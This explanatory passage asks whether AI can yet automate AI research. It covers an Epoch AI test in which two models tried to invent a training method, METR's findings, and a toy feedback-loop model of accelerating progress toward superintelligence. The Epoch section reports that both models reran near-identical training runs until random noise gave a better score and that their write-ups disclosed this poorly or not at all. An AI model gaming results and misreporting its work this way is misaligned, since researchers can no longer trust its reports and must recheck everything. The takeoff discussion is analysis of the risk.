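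These figures are very sensitive to the square-root assumption. A much smaller gain would be enough to double the overall pace if progress depended mostly on labour, but even a tenfold gain could not double it if progress depended mostly on experiments.

### An attempt to invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do a whole research project themselves. Owen and Bye chose a recent human-written paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and the task of inventing a method that would beat a strong baseline.

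Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Sol had apparently borrowed from methods it already knew. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups disclosed this poorly or not at all. A researcher would have had to check everything, which removes part of the benefit of using AI.

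Newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the known technique, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to and gave up after several failed experiments, so part of the difficulty was in making the idea work. Epoch AI used a single paper, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about research in general. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

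METR's and Epoch AI's results can both be right. Anthropic's researchers choose the problems and check the work, while models write code and run experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes a similar division of labour across the industry. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however quick the models became. Automating that last tenth could then speed up research more than any earlier improvement, which is one way that steady progress in the models might produce a jump in the speed of research.

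### One-time gains and growth that feeds on itself

A catch-up jump uses up a stock of unused ability. A feedback loop is different, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next improvement. The two can look identical at first. This invented example shows how many years' worth of old progress a field makes in each year:

| Year | One-time catch-up | Lasting faster pace | Feedback loop |
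|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.75 |
| Years ahead of trend after four years | 1 | 4 | 12.25 |

The first row is close to what METR measured at Anthropic, so a single year's total can't distinguish the three columns. Data from within the year help a little. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one step up, at the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise little change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes that reading much harder to defend. This counts against a purely one-time gain but leaves the other two columns open. Epoch AI's data on reasoning models likewise showed a small initial jump followed by faster growth.

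Whether a loop speeds up or dies out depends on two quantities. Suppose that each doubling of AI's research ability makes research 1.6 times as fast, but that the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much work. It will then take 1.3/1.6, or 81%, as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes a year and the ratio stays the same, the times form a series that adds up to only about five years:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 years

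Real progress would hit some limit before completing infinitely many doublings, but it could become extremely fast first. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the ratio would be 2/1.6, or 1.25, and progress would slow instead. Nobody has published good estimates of both quantities for AI research as a whole.

AI Impacts was sceptical of this argument because feedback loops are common and rarely become strong enough to dominate, but said that quantitative evidence of an unusually fast and persistent loop would change its view. METR's assessment is a first piece of such evidence, but it covers one company over about a year. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists limits that could still appear, including computation and the need to collect data from real-world experiments. Cotra, by contrast, takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration compounds, in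 which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

None of this requires a discontinuity. Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it, and a doubled pace with people still in charge looks a lot like the mediocre stage. But the time between the two stages may be short. In a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, described in Astral Codex Ten, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. That would be gradual in Christiano's sense but still leave governments very little time to react.
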